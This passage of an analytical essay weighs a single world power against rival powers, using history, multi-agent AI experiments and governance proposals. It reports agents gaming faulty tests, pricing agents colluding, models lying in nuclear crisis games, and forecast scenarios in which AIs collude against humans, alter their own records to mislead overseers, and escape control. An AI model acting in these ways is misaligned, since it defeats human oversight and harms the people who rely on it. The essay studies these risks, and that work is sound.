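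The price was frequent war and heavy taxation. Scheidel acknowledged in an interview, Stanford News' *The absence of the Roman Empire fueled Western civilization, Stanford scholar says*, that Europe's rivalries caused great suffering over 1,500 years. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, compare what the two systems cost:

| | Europe | China |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 114 in the year 1300 | Fewer than 80 in total from AD 0 to 1800 |
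| Tax per person in 1750, in grams of silver | 58 | 12 |
| The same tax as a share of bare subsistence | 27% | 6% |
| Wars before 1750 with more than 5 million deaths | 2 | 5 |

The last row is surprising, because wars between settled states were more common in Europe. China's wars were rarer but could bring down the government of the whole country. China's population fell by about 30 million, or a third, between 1223 and 1292, during the Mongol conquest. Ko and colleagues warn that all such death tolls are highly speculative, but the pattern fits the argument that a singleton concentrates risk, since unity saved China money in normal times but made its failures much larger.

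They also explain that China kept reuniting because its main threat came from nomads to the north, which gave its regions reason to pay for a common defence. Europe, by contrast, faced smaller threats from several directions. They estimate that each additional nomadic attack per decade raised the long-run probability of unification by 6 to 8 percentage points. A danger that all states recognised as shared, such as an AI outside anyone's control, might similarly push them towards a common authority.

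Europe's division lasted partly because coalitions formed against the Habsburgs, Louis XIV and Napoleon. Such division doesn't always last. Ancient China was also divided among competing kingdoms until one of them, Qin, conquered the other six between 230 and 221 BC.

### Doubts about the European case

It's hard to know whether division caused Europe's growth. Europe had been divided for more than a thousand years before the Industrial Revolution, and for much of that time it was poorer than China. The historian Kenneth Pomeranz argues that the most advanced parts of China and Europe were at a similar level until the late eighteenth century, and that Europe pulled ahead because of coal and its colonies. Scheidel replies that Europe acquired colonies because its states were competing. Koyama finds Scheidel's argument fairly persuasive but says nobody can yet tell how much division mattered.

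Turchin (2020), in *The Great Escape*, suggests testing the theory against other places. Gunpowder weapons developed quickly in China when it was divided and very slowly when it was united. Classical Greece and medieval northern Italy were also divided and inventive. These examples are better evidence than the European case alone, though people may be more likely to remember divided regions that flourished than those that stayed poor. Koyama adds that the Greek and Italian city-states were too small to defend themselves against large neighbours. So the number of states may matter less than whether each is big enough to survive.

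Turchin accepts that competition between states drove progress, but doubts that the division of power within them was important. If he is right, a singleton that let its regions govern themselves might preserve variety but lose the pressure that made rulers adopt better policies. That pressure came largely from the danger of conquest: Poland-Lithuania, for example, failed to reform in time and was divided up by its neighbours.

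Europe's rivalry also harmed people elsewhere, including the peoples of the Americas whom competing states colonised. And its benefits depended on the continent being able to survive its wars. The Second World War killed at least 60 million people even though nuclear weapons appeared only at the end. Rivalry that brought progress when states fought with pikes and muskets may not be a good model for states with engineered diseases.

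### How totalitarian regimes ended

Bryan Caplan's worry about a totalitarian world government depends on how much outside rivals had to do with the end of earlier totalitarian regimes. In some of the worst cases, foreign armies were decisive:

| Regime | How it ended or changed | Part played by outside powers |
|---|---|---|
| Fascist Italy, 1922–1943 | The king dismissed Mussolini after the Allies landed in Sicily | Very large |
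| Nazi Germany, 1933–1945 | Allied armies conquered it | Decisive |
| Khmer Rouge Cambodia, 1975–1979 | Vietnam invaded | Decisive |
| Soviet Union, 1922–1991 | Terror eased after Stalin died in 1953, and the state broke up after Gorbachev's reforms | Disputed |
| Maoist China, 1949–1976 | Mao died and his successors changed course, but the party still rules | Mostly by example |
| North Korea, since 1948 | It has survived two successions | Chinese support has helped it last |

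The Soviet case is the most contested. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline and the cost of competing with the West left Soviet leaders little choice but to retreat. Archie Brown, a historian of the Soviet Union, gives more credit to Gorbachev's ideas. In *Armageddon Averted* (2001), Stephen Kotkin argues that the system could have survived in a weakened state for years if Gorbachev had not tried to reform it.

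Even if the decision to reform came from inside a country, other countries affected what its reformers wanted. Boris Yeltsin visited a Texas supermarket in 1989 and was shaken by how much ordinary Americans could buy. Deng Xiaoping toured Japanese factories in 1978, shortly before China began its market reforms.

Rivalry also helped create these regimes. The First World War brought down the Russian monarchy and gave the Bolsheviks a chance to take power, and the German government let Lenin cross its territory because it wanted Russia out of the war. Soviet armies later imposed communist governments on much of Eastern Europe. China backed the Khmer Rouge before and after the Vietnamese invasion. North Korea has lasted for almost eighty years beside a much richer and freer neighbour, which shows that a good example across the border isn't enough to end a regime that controls information and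 has a powerful protector.

Rival states were an important means of ending totalitarian rule, but an unreliable and very destructive one. Without them, Nazi Germany might have lasted far longer. Hitler would still have died eventually, but nobody knows what his successors would have done.

### How many great powers are most peaceful

Scholars of international relations have argued for decades about whether one, two or many great powers are safest. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz favoured two, because each then knows who the threat is and relies mainly on its own strength. With several, a state may have to follow an ally it needs into war, as Germany followed Austria-Hungary in 1914, or may leave others to stop an aggressor, as Britain and France did in the 1930s.

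Karl Deutsch and J. David Singer argued in 1964 that more powers make war less likely. Two powers form one pair and five powers form ten, so each has more possible partners and less attention for any one enemy. But each pair is also an opportunity for a quarrel, and counting pairs can't settle which effect is stronger.

Wohlforth made the case for one power in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999). After the Soviet collapse, he argued, the United States was so far ahead that no state could hope to win a struggle for leadership, which removed a major cause of great-power war. Nuno Monteiro replied in *Unrest Assured* (2011) that a dominant state can still fight smaller ones, and that these have nobody to protect them. He compared how often great powers were at war:

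| Number of great powers | Share of great-power years spent at war |
|---|---|
| Several | 18% |
| Two | 16% |
| One | 59% |

The last figure is based only on the United States, which was fighting in 13 of the 22 years covered. None of these wars was against another great power. Together they killed far fewer people than either world war, so a ranking by deaths would be very different.

An older study by Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey (1972) covered 1820 to 1965. It found that war among major powers increased with the concentration of power in the nineteenth century but decreased with it in the twentieth. Dividing those years into five-year periods gives only about thirty observations. The effect of having two powers after 1945 is also hard to separate from the effect of nuclear weapons.

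"Unipolar" has a weaker meaning in this literature than in debates about AI. In the 1990s, the United States could not disarm Russia or tax China. Wohlforth's argument may support having one clear leader among independent states, but it isn't evidence about how well a singleton would govern once nobody could resist it.

### What AI could change

The rulers in these cases were all mortal, which gave their successors a chance to change course. Stalin's successors began releasing prisoners within weeks of his death, and Mao's successors arrested his closest radical allies within a month. AI that could enforce a dead ruler's goals would remove that chance.

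Rulers also needed people to carry out their orders. In August 1991 Soviet hard-liners tried to take power from Gorbachev, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Conquerors had the same problem on a larger scale. In January 1946 thousands of American soldiers in Manila and elsewhere protested, demanding to be sent home, only months after their country had become the sole nuclear power. Any plan to dominate the world would have required millions of them to stay, but a robot army would not depend on soldiers' willingness to serve.

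Dependence on workers and taxpayers also limited what rulers could do. European kings called parliaments because they needed money, and in 1980 Polish strikers forced a communist government to recognise Solidarity, an independent trade union that soon had about ten million members. A state whose AI does the work and produces its revenue would have little reason to make such concessions. It could also occupy another country without the inhabitants' cooperation, which might make conquest worthwhile in cases where Britain had preferred trade.

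Rival powers could still restrain a government that had escaped all these limits, because their ability to do so doesn't depend on its subjects' consent or its ruler's death. But they would have to act before it got too far ahead. Coalitions had years to form against Napoleon, and Britain's competitors had decades to catch up, but rivals might have only months to respond to a lead in AI.

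## Experiments on whether groups of AI agents check one another

Anyone who expects many AIs to be safer than one assumes that some of them will restrain the others. When one AI cheats or seeks power, another has to notice, be willing to act, and be strong enough to restrain it. It also must not share the fault. Researchers have begun to test parts of this assumption on AI agents, which are language models that use tools and carry out tasks with little human direction.

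### Why AIs might side with one another

One plan for controlling misaligned AIs is to make them watch each other. Two AIs that want different things have no loyalty to each other, so each might report the other for a reward from people. But the AIs may be able to offer each other more. Suppose two equally strong AIs could take over the world together and split it evenly, while people offer a tenth of the world's resources to an AI that stays loyal. If an AI that joins a failed plot gets nothing, it does better on average by joining whenever the plot has more than a 20% chance of success. An offer of three-tenths would raise that threshold to 60%, if the AIs believed that people would keep their promise.

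Rival colonial powers often hated each other more than they hated the peoples whose land they wanted, yet they still agreed on how to divide it. They negotiated constantly and seldom included local leaders. Superintelligent AIs might bargain in seconds, hide messages in ordinary text, or inspect each other's programs to verify a promise. If they reasoned alike, they might even predict each other's choices without communicating. People couldn't join such a deal on equal terms, because they couldn't tell whether an AI's promise was genuine.

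Different goals alone won't stop misaligned AIs from cooperating, but it doesn't follow that all AIs would unite against people. Aligned AIs could instead join people in the kind of coalition Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe, while misaligned AIs with unrelated goals would have to bargain over everything.

Cotra expects every country's military to end up wholly dependent on AI for protection against other countries' AI-run militaries. If the American and Chinese systems were both severely misaligned, she thinks they might cooperate to disempower both governments, even if their goals differed.

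This happens in AI 2027, a forecast written as a story. The leading American and Chinese AIs agree to support each other against humans, and each persuades its own government that the other country is building terrifying weapons. They then propose a peace treaty that replaces them both with Consensus-1, a successor they designed together. People think Consensus-1 will serve both countries, but it carries out a compromise between the two AIs and later wipes out humanity. The story doesn't fully explain why the American AI agrees to compromise. It is far more capable than the Chinese one by then, so it might do better to wait and win alone.

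*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the same group, the AI Futures Project, adds an aligned AI, Elara-3. The US government orders Elara-3 and a misaligned AI, Agent-4, to test each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and draws attention to whatever looks suspicious about Elara-3, so human experts can't be sure which to believe. Agent-4 escapes and allies itself with a misaligned Chinese AI. The three AIs eventually divide up space, with a quarter going to Elara-3 and the people it serves.

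The misaligned AIs in this scenario can't trust each other, since each would betray the other once it could win alone. At first they cooperate because neither can win without the other, and later they help build a new AI to enforce the deal. An aligned AI has the advantages of honesty and human support, but it may have to ask permission before it acts. Both scenarios describe how an alliance might work but give no evidence that one would form, though experiments can test some of the steps.

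### How cheating spreads through a team

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct program failed it. They were instructed not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code aimed at the faulty test in order to pass it, for example by making its program return the answer the test required.

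Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams of 4 or 16 and could open a file of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

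Vaid then varied what the agents saw:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| An accepted cheat, plus a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An accepted cheat, plus a teammate's warning in the team chat | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat, plus the same warning | 20% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

Agents seem to have taken acceptance as permission to cheat. In the first round, before anyone had seen a teammate's code, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents working alone who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams who saw an empty file and no such sentence. A teammate's cheat also gave agents a working method, which may be why many copied cheats that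 a reviewer had rejected.

The reviewer's results complicate the idea that AIs will restrain each other. The reviewer was the same model as the workers, and it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, so it could recognize cheating and wasn't inclined to excuse it in its copies. But 59 of the 172 workers who then saw the cheat still broke the rule. Noticing the misconduct and objecting to it weren't enough to stop them, because the reviewer could only label the work.

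Honest agents had more success if they spoke up early. When agents could see one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two reduced it to 2. The warnings named the faulty test and repeated the rule. Once the automatic check had accepted a cheat, a warning helped much less.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents who cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted agent began cheating to 30% three rounds later, or to only 12% if honest agents posted warnings. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These last two figures are weaker evidence of causation than the team experiments, because Vaid didn't control which agents had cheating neighbours after the start.

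Agents carried the habit of cheating over to new tasks only under some conditions. Within one conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the second problem.

Every OpenAI model Vaid tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This is some evidence that different developers' AIs can fail independently. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the result doesn't show that Anthropic's models are generally more reliable.

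About four-fifths of Vaid's agents were copies of one model, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. Even so, the experiments reveal a serious problem with testing AIs one at a time, because a model that behaves well alone may behave badly as soon as it sees others misbehave without consequences.

### Whether different models make the same mistakes

Using several AIs adds little protection if they all overlook the same danger. In 2025 Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three equally likely wrong answers, independent mistakes would match a third of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

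Another 2025 study, by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, found that models' mistakes become more similar as their abilities improve, and that models acting as judges favour models that resemble them. Real AIs therefore seem to fall between the independent and the identical AIs of the earlier calculations, and may be becoming more alike. But these studies measured wrong answers, not dishonesty or a desire for power, so two models that miss the same physics question could still react differently to a teammate's cheating.

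So far, similarity between AIs has often made it harder for them to coordinate, though it might make it easier for them to conspire. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model eight coloured balls to collect without communicating. If both chose the same ball, neither got it. Two agents choosing at random would collide one time in eight. With randomness switched off, the copies reasoned identically, so after each collision they changed their choices in the same way and collided again. They never completed the task.

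Asking each agent to predict the other helped only partly. Their predictions were more than 90% accurate when they had to choose the same target, but only about 30% accurate when they had to choose different ones. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) similarly found that copies of one model often failed to settle on a shared convention, and that renaming the available actions could change what they did.

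Today's agents would therefore be unreliable at conspiring without communicating, even with exact copies of themselves. This is only mildly reassuring. Yuan and colleagues raised the success rate across their tests from 71.1% to 99.6% without further training by telling each agent to work out a division of labour from the scene and then take the part that matched its publicly known role, such as leader or follower. More capable AIs might find this method themselves, and most real agents can send each other messages anyway.

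### Sharing a common resource

AIs that coexist must be able to share resources they all need. The best-known test of this is GovSim, a 2024 simulation in which agents fish from the same lake. Each month, for up to 12 months, the agents decide how much to catch and then talk, according to *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). If they catch too much, the fish can't recover and the game ends. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) reports that most models in the original study exhausted the lake, although larger commercial ones survived more often.

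Later models do better under some conditions. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) had four copies of a model share a fund of $120 for 12 rounds. Whatever they left doubled after each round, up to the original $120, and the fund collapsed if less than $12 remained. An agent's score was a third of what it took plus a quarter of what was left in the fund. Taking another $3 therefore raised an agent's score in that round by 0.25 points but lowered each of the others' scores by 0.75.

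Borah compared four equal agents with groups in which one agent moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. A "boss" could take up to $30, like everyone else, but a "king" could take everything that was left. In the last version, the king also told the others how much was in the fund and could lie about it. For six of the eleven models, the number of runs out of five in which the fund lasted all 12 rounds was:

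| Model | Four equals | Boss | King | King who could lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The experiment is weaker evidence for keeping power equal than it first appears, because the less powerful agents couldn't restrain the king by talking, punishing or forming a coalition. It tests how models use unchecked power, and most of them used it badly. In the successful runs that Borah describes for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little until the last round and then took a large share. A king that expects the game to end has less reason to be careful, so good behaviour in early rounds is weak evidence of good intentions.

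Lack of understanding doesn't explain most of the failures. GPT-4o-mini always chose a sustainable amount when Borah asked it separately, but as king it emptied the fund almost at once. o4-mini detected every false announcement in a separate test, yet all its groups with a lying king collapsed. Vaid's reviewer likewise spotted the problem but didn't stop it.

Agents can also ruin a shared resource when none of them has special power. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four copies of a GPT, Gemini or Grok model access to a shared store of electricity and told each to keep its own supply running. The store refilled fastest when partly full. All three models preserved it as long as demand didn't exceed this maximum refill rate. When demand was 20% above the maximum, they drained the store, and within five to seven rounds it was refilling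 more slowly than the maximum rate.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even users who cared only about their own supply would have preserved the store if they valued each round's supply at 95% of the previous round's. The agents acted as if they were much less patient. But they couldn't communicate or see what the others had taken, so a group that could identify and confront heavy users might have done better.

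Groups with that ability don't always use it. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), five agents sharing a fishery could write rules as short computer programs and vote on them. The rules could fine agents for catching too much, transfer resources or expel a member. In the hardest version, the fishery couldn't feed all five. The agents readily drafted rules that would have saved the group by removing members, but almost never passed them. I wouldn't count this simply as a failure to enforce rules, because the expelled agents needn't have done anything wrong. Reluctance to sacrifice the innocent is welcome, but an AI that refused to act against any other AI would be bad at keeping other AIs in check.

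Greater ability doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) tested games in which agents could pay to punish those who didn't contribute. According to Borah's summary, models built for step-by-step reasoning more often avoided paying for punishment and relied on others' contributions. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) told agents to cooperate and made sure they lost nothing by helping. Several capable models still withheld information from teammates, though a small reward for sharing largely fixed this.

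### Collusion over prices

Cooperation between AIs isn't always good for everyone else. Suppose two shops sell identical goods that cost them $6 each, and 100 customers a week buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $10 and split the customers equally, each earns $200 a week. A shop that cuts its price to $9 earns $300 that week, but if the other then drops to $6 and stays there, neither earns anything afterwards. Two patient shops can therefore keep prices high without discussing it.

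In 2020 the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple pricing programs could learn to collude by trial and error. When one program cut its price, the others punished it with cuts of their own and then gradually returned to high prices. In 2024 Sara Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents based on GPT-4, which needed no such training, quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, although nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions substantially affected the prices. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite another 2024 study in which agents divided up a market, and a 2026 study that also found collusion.

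The customers in these experiments are in roughly the position people would be in if AIs allied against them. They lose because the sellers cooperate with one another, and each seller may be doing exactly what its owner wants. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) use such cases in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* to argue that aligning each AI separately isn't enough. They also imagine the opposite failure, in which competing booking agents reserve tables they may not need, restaurants overbook in response, and people go hungry while dining rooms are half empty.

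Keeping prices high is much easier than taking over a country, because sellers can see each other's prices, lose little if an attempt fails, and can try again every day. An AI that proposed a takeover to the wrong partner might not get a second chance.

### Simulated crises between states

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how AI models behave as leaders of rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games. On every turn, each side announced an intended action and secretly chose its actual one, which could be different. The choices ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident.

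| Model | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14%, both times because of an accident |

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The most conciliatory action any of them took was to return to the starting position, in about 7% of choices. Threats provoked escalation more often than compliance, and conflict sped up when both sides found each other's threats believable.

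GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game when there was no deadline, but with a deadline it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won 75% of them. Its opponents had learned to expect restraint and were sometimes caught off guard on the last turn. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain all of the change.

These results cast doubt on the hope that intelligent powers will find a settlement that both prefer to war. They are weaker evidence about real crises, because nobody dies in a simulation and because every game ended with a winner, which made compromise less attractive than it would be between states that both want to survive.

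The games are also evidence that AIs would not easily ally with each other. The models' actions matched their announcements only about 70% of the time, and Gemini's only half the time. Claude was reliable when little was at stake, which built trust, but went further than it had announced once the crisis turned nuclear. AIs that deceive each other this readily would struggle to keep to a secret bargain against people unless they could make their promises binding.

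### From test games to powerful rivals

None of these agents had anything of its own to lose. An agent whose code a reviewer rejected didn't lose money, computing power or the chance to run again, and a king that emptied the fund suffered no harm itself. AIs that controlled armies or companies would have much stronger reasons both to restrain a dangerous rival and to avoid a damaging fight with one. They would also deal with each other for years, which would make a reputation for keeping promises more valuable than in a game of 12 rounds.

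Most experiments also used copies of a single model, whereas a multipolar world would probably contain systems from several developers, with different owners and different information. Using copies is a good way to test how a fault spreads through one company's AI workforce, but it reveals little about whether one company's AI would resist another's.

More capable AIs might overcome some of the failures. Agents that can't divide eight balls between them today may coordinate easily in a few years, which would help them both keep the peace and conspire. Greater capability may be less likely to stop agents from copying what others get away with, since people do it too. Such copying requires no hostile goal, so it could weaken the checks between AIs well before any of them wanted to seize power.

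Vaid's reviewer and Borah's subordinates could recognise a problem but had no power to correct it. A closer test of the case for many AIs would use models from several developers, let one model gain a lasting advantage by breaking the rules, and let the others take that advantage away by giving up something of their own.

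## Arrangements between a single power and open rivalry

People who want neither a world ruler nor unrestrained rivalry have proposed several arrangements in between. The arrangements differ mainly in who could stop a dangerous project and what else the power to stop it would let them do.

### An enforcer with only a few rules

One proposal is an authority that enforces a handful of rules, such as bans on engineered diseases and on attacks between states, and leaves everything else to the existing powers. It could still be a singleton by Bostrom's broad definition. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a version run by AI. Governments would give AIs the "sovereignty layer" of government, which includes control of nuclear weapons, once researchers were very sure that the AIs were aligned. People would keep the "policy layer", so a president would still make day-to-day decisions,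 but the AI would refuse to launch missiles for someone attempting a coup.

This would reduce the danger of wars, coups and broken treaties, but only if the AI was aligned and the rules remained few. Enforcing even a narrow-sounding rule, such as a ban on engineered diseases, might require watching every biology laboratory on Earth. An enforcer strong enough to disarm any state could also force it to change its tax laws. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a post that calls for decentralised alternatives, warns that large institutions tend to extend their mandates, that ultimate power attracts ruthless people, and that a central system gives attackers a single target. It adds that rival nuclear powers might strike first if they expected one project to take over.

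How the enforcer gets its power also matters. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that after a fast takeoff, the first project might be able to disarm every other military without bloodshed. The project could then give power back, but nobody could force it to, so the other powers would have to negotiate any limits beforehand.

### A lead for the democracies

Others want a group of democracies to stay ahead of other countries. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that such a coalition secure its supply chain, deny rivals advanced chips, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that support it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable lead would also make AI safer, because the leader could use part of it to work on alignment. He expected treaties between rivals to fail, since either side could break the agreement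 and win within months.

The plan addresses the danger that a dictatorship wins the race and the danger that the race is too close for anyone to be careful. But Chinese models are only about seven months behind, so a coalition that used six months of its lead to work on safety would be only about one month ahead.

The physicist Max Tegmark objects in *The Hopium Wars* that only the machines would win a race between the United States and China, so the strategy is against American interests whatever one's views on ethics or geopolitics. Whether he is right depends on how long alignment takes. If a few extra months are enough, a lead could be extremely valuable. But Kokotajlo says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* that alignment will probably take more than a year, and that human researchers without AI help might not solve it even in a decade. Today's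 leads are short, so Tegmark has the stronger argument.

A coalition could also run a single joint project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively judges this the best feasible option. According to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, such a project would probably leave more time for safety than regulated private companies would, because it would have fewer competitors, but it would concentrate power and might reduce innovation. It would be more feasible than a project led by the United Nations, but less legitimate and less likely to include China. Excluding China could lead to the race or war that the coalition wanted to avoid.

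### Shared ownership

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) sets out a model in which one or several companies develop AGI and sell shares to people and governments around the world. Even strategic rivals could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, partly because a rival that owns some of the winning company has less reason to attack it. The government of the company's home country would set safety rules and could halt development, but it would promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. Some data centres would be abroad, where other governments could seize them if the home government broke its promise.

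Bostrom argues that worldwide share ownership would be fairer than nationalisation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. If all Americans owned equal parts of a nationalised project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans make up about 4% of the world's population. He estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for worldwide share ownership. That is still extremely unequal, and people too poor to buy shares would depend on taxes, charities or their governments for any benefit.

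*Open global investment comparisons and critique* lists several objections to the open global investment model. Governments may be unable to promise credibly not to seize the company, and the model does little about misuse or AI that escapes control. The writer Wei Dai objects that it would reward company leaders and early investors for increasing the risk to everyone. Bostrom answers that governments could add safety measures, that moral criticism is a better response to past recklessness than retroactive financial punishment, and that strong demand for American bonds shows investors still trust the United States to keep its commitments.

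The reply about bonds isn't very convincing. Repaying debts in ordinary times is much easier than leaving superintelligence in private hands during a crisis. Shareholders also depend on courts to enforce their votes, and a company with a decisive strategic advantage could ignore the courts. Shared ownership therefore gives rivals a good reason to keep the peace before superintelligence arrives, but much less protection afterwards. Bostrom proposes it tentatively, as an improved version of the present system.

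### Rules for the leading companies

Cotra proposes two requirements to stop the leading AI company from gaining the power of a state. The company would have to sell any model it uses internally, and it would have to train its AI to obey the law rather than the company. Internal controls would make it hard for the chief executive to secretly train the AI to do otherwise, and a third party would check compliance with both requirements. Cotra prefers this to keeping several companies at the same level, which would be difficult to arrange and would leave each of them less time for safety.

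The requirement to sell would prevent a company from keeping a large private advantage, but it would also spread dangerous abilities faster. Anthropic's two-month restriction of Mythos Preview gave selected organisations time to repair their software. Under Cotra's rule, Anthropic would have had to offer the model to everyone or stop using it. An exception for dangerous models would solve this problem, but it would exempt the models that would give a company the most power, since those are also the most dangerous.

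AI that obeys the law would refuse to help an executive stage a coup, but it would offer less protection against a government that could rewrite the law or decide how the AI interprets it. One of Cotra's readers thinks governments are more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully, which would give the executive branch much control over the values AI learns.

### Wide access and better defences

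Widespread access to AI, which Naam favours, is safest if defence is easier than attack, so some of its supporters want to make defence easier. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls his version of this approach "d/acc", where *d* can stand for "defensive" or "decentralised" and *acc* for "acceleration". He wants faster progress on technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as secure software and air filters that remove viruses.

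*Multipolar AI is Underrated* gives the example of seL4, a small program at the core of some secure computer systems. Each part of such a system can use only the memory and devices it has permission for, so an attacker who breaks into one part can't automatically take over the rest. Mathematicians can prove that this separation holds. Autonomous systems protected by seL4 withstood a hacking challenge run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. The post suggests requiring the National Security Agency, which collects software flaws for spying, to disclose them so that companies can fix them.

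The post also proposes addressing coordination problems by giving each person an AI agent that finds partners, negotiates deals and reads other agents' code to check that they will keep their promises. Millions of people might then be able to keep agreements without a central enforcer. But the same ability could also help misaligned AIs reach a reliable agreement against people.

Better defences can't deal with every danger. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that he considers misuse by small groups mostly manageable, except for biological weapons, where attack may be easier than defence. Wide access would also offer little protection if one company pulled far ahead, because last year's AI might be useless against this year's. The post acknowledges that takeover attempts and the spread of dangerous technology are real risks, and argues only that decentralised futures deserve more attention.

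### Treaties that rivals can check

A treaty could let several powers keep their independence while restraining the most dangerous projects. The parties would need a way to detect cheating. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that serious efforts could make it possible to verify compliance with rules on AI in large data centres within a few years. Under one scheme, each country's data centres would contain special-purpose monitoring hardware. The rivals would also build a data centre, which they would all inspect and then use to analyse one another's records without exposing secrets.

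IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the US government help companies develop this technology and build a fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to find ways to monitor other countries' computing power without their cooperation, and wants the US to extend its lead. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* explains that such measures should be cheap or useful even if AI never takes over AI research. These measures could help the US prepare for either a treaty or a race.

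Detecting a violation doesn't stop it. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran worked for little more than two years before the United States withdrew. A state that left an AI treaty might need only months to gain an advantage that the others could never reverse.

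### A slowdown until 2040

The most detailed plan for such a treaty is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 and also known as Plan A. The project recommends the plan but puts the chance that governments will do something like it at only 5–20%. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 without a deal. In November, the project moved its forecast of an intelligence explosion to 2027, which is before the scenario's deal takes effect.

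The United States and China would begin by taking joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They would use customer records to trace existing chips, then move them to licensed data centres that the other country could inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips. The initial monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

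Companies keep improving their AI up to a limit that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s the limit stops rising at about the level of the best human experts. By then the economy can double every year, only 8% of Americans have paid work, and a "citizens' dividend" supports everyone else. Vast numbers of expert-level AIs work on alignment in guarded data centres, where AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. The pause can continue while alignment remains unsolved, but if the AIs solve it, governments hand over the sovereignty layer in about 2040 and superintelligence follows.

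The *AI 2040 transparency plan* proposes that each country regulate its own companies, without a world regulator. Under what it calls "total research transparency", anyone could see nearly all the code, experiments and AI reasoning involved in developing new models. Only the finished models, some of the training data and a few other details would remain secret. Rivals could then check one another for hidden loyalties and dangerous methods. A company would also have less reason to race for a better algorithm, because its competitors would see it as soon as the company did.

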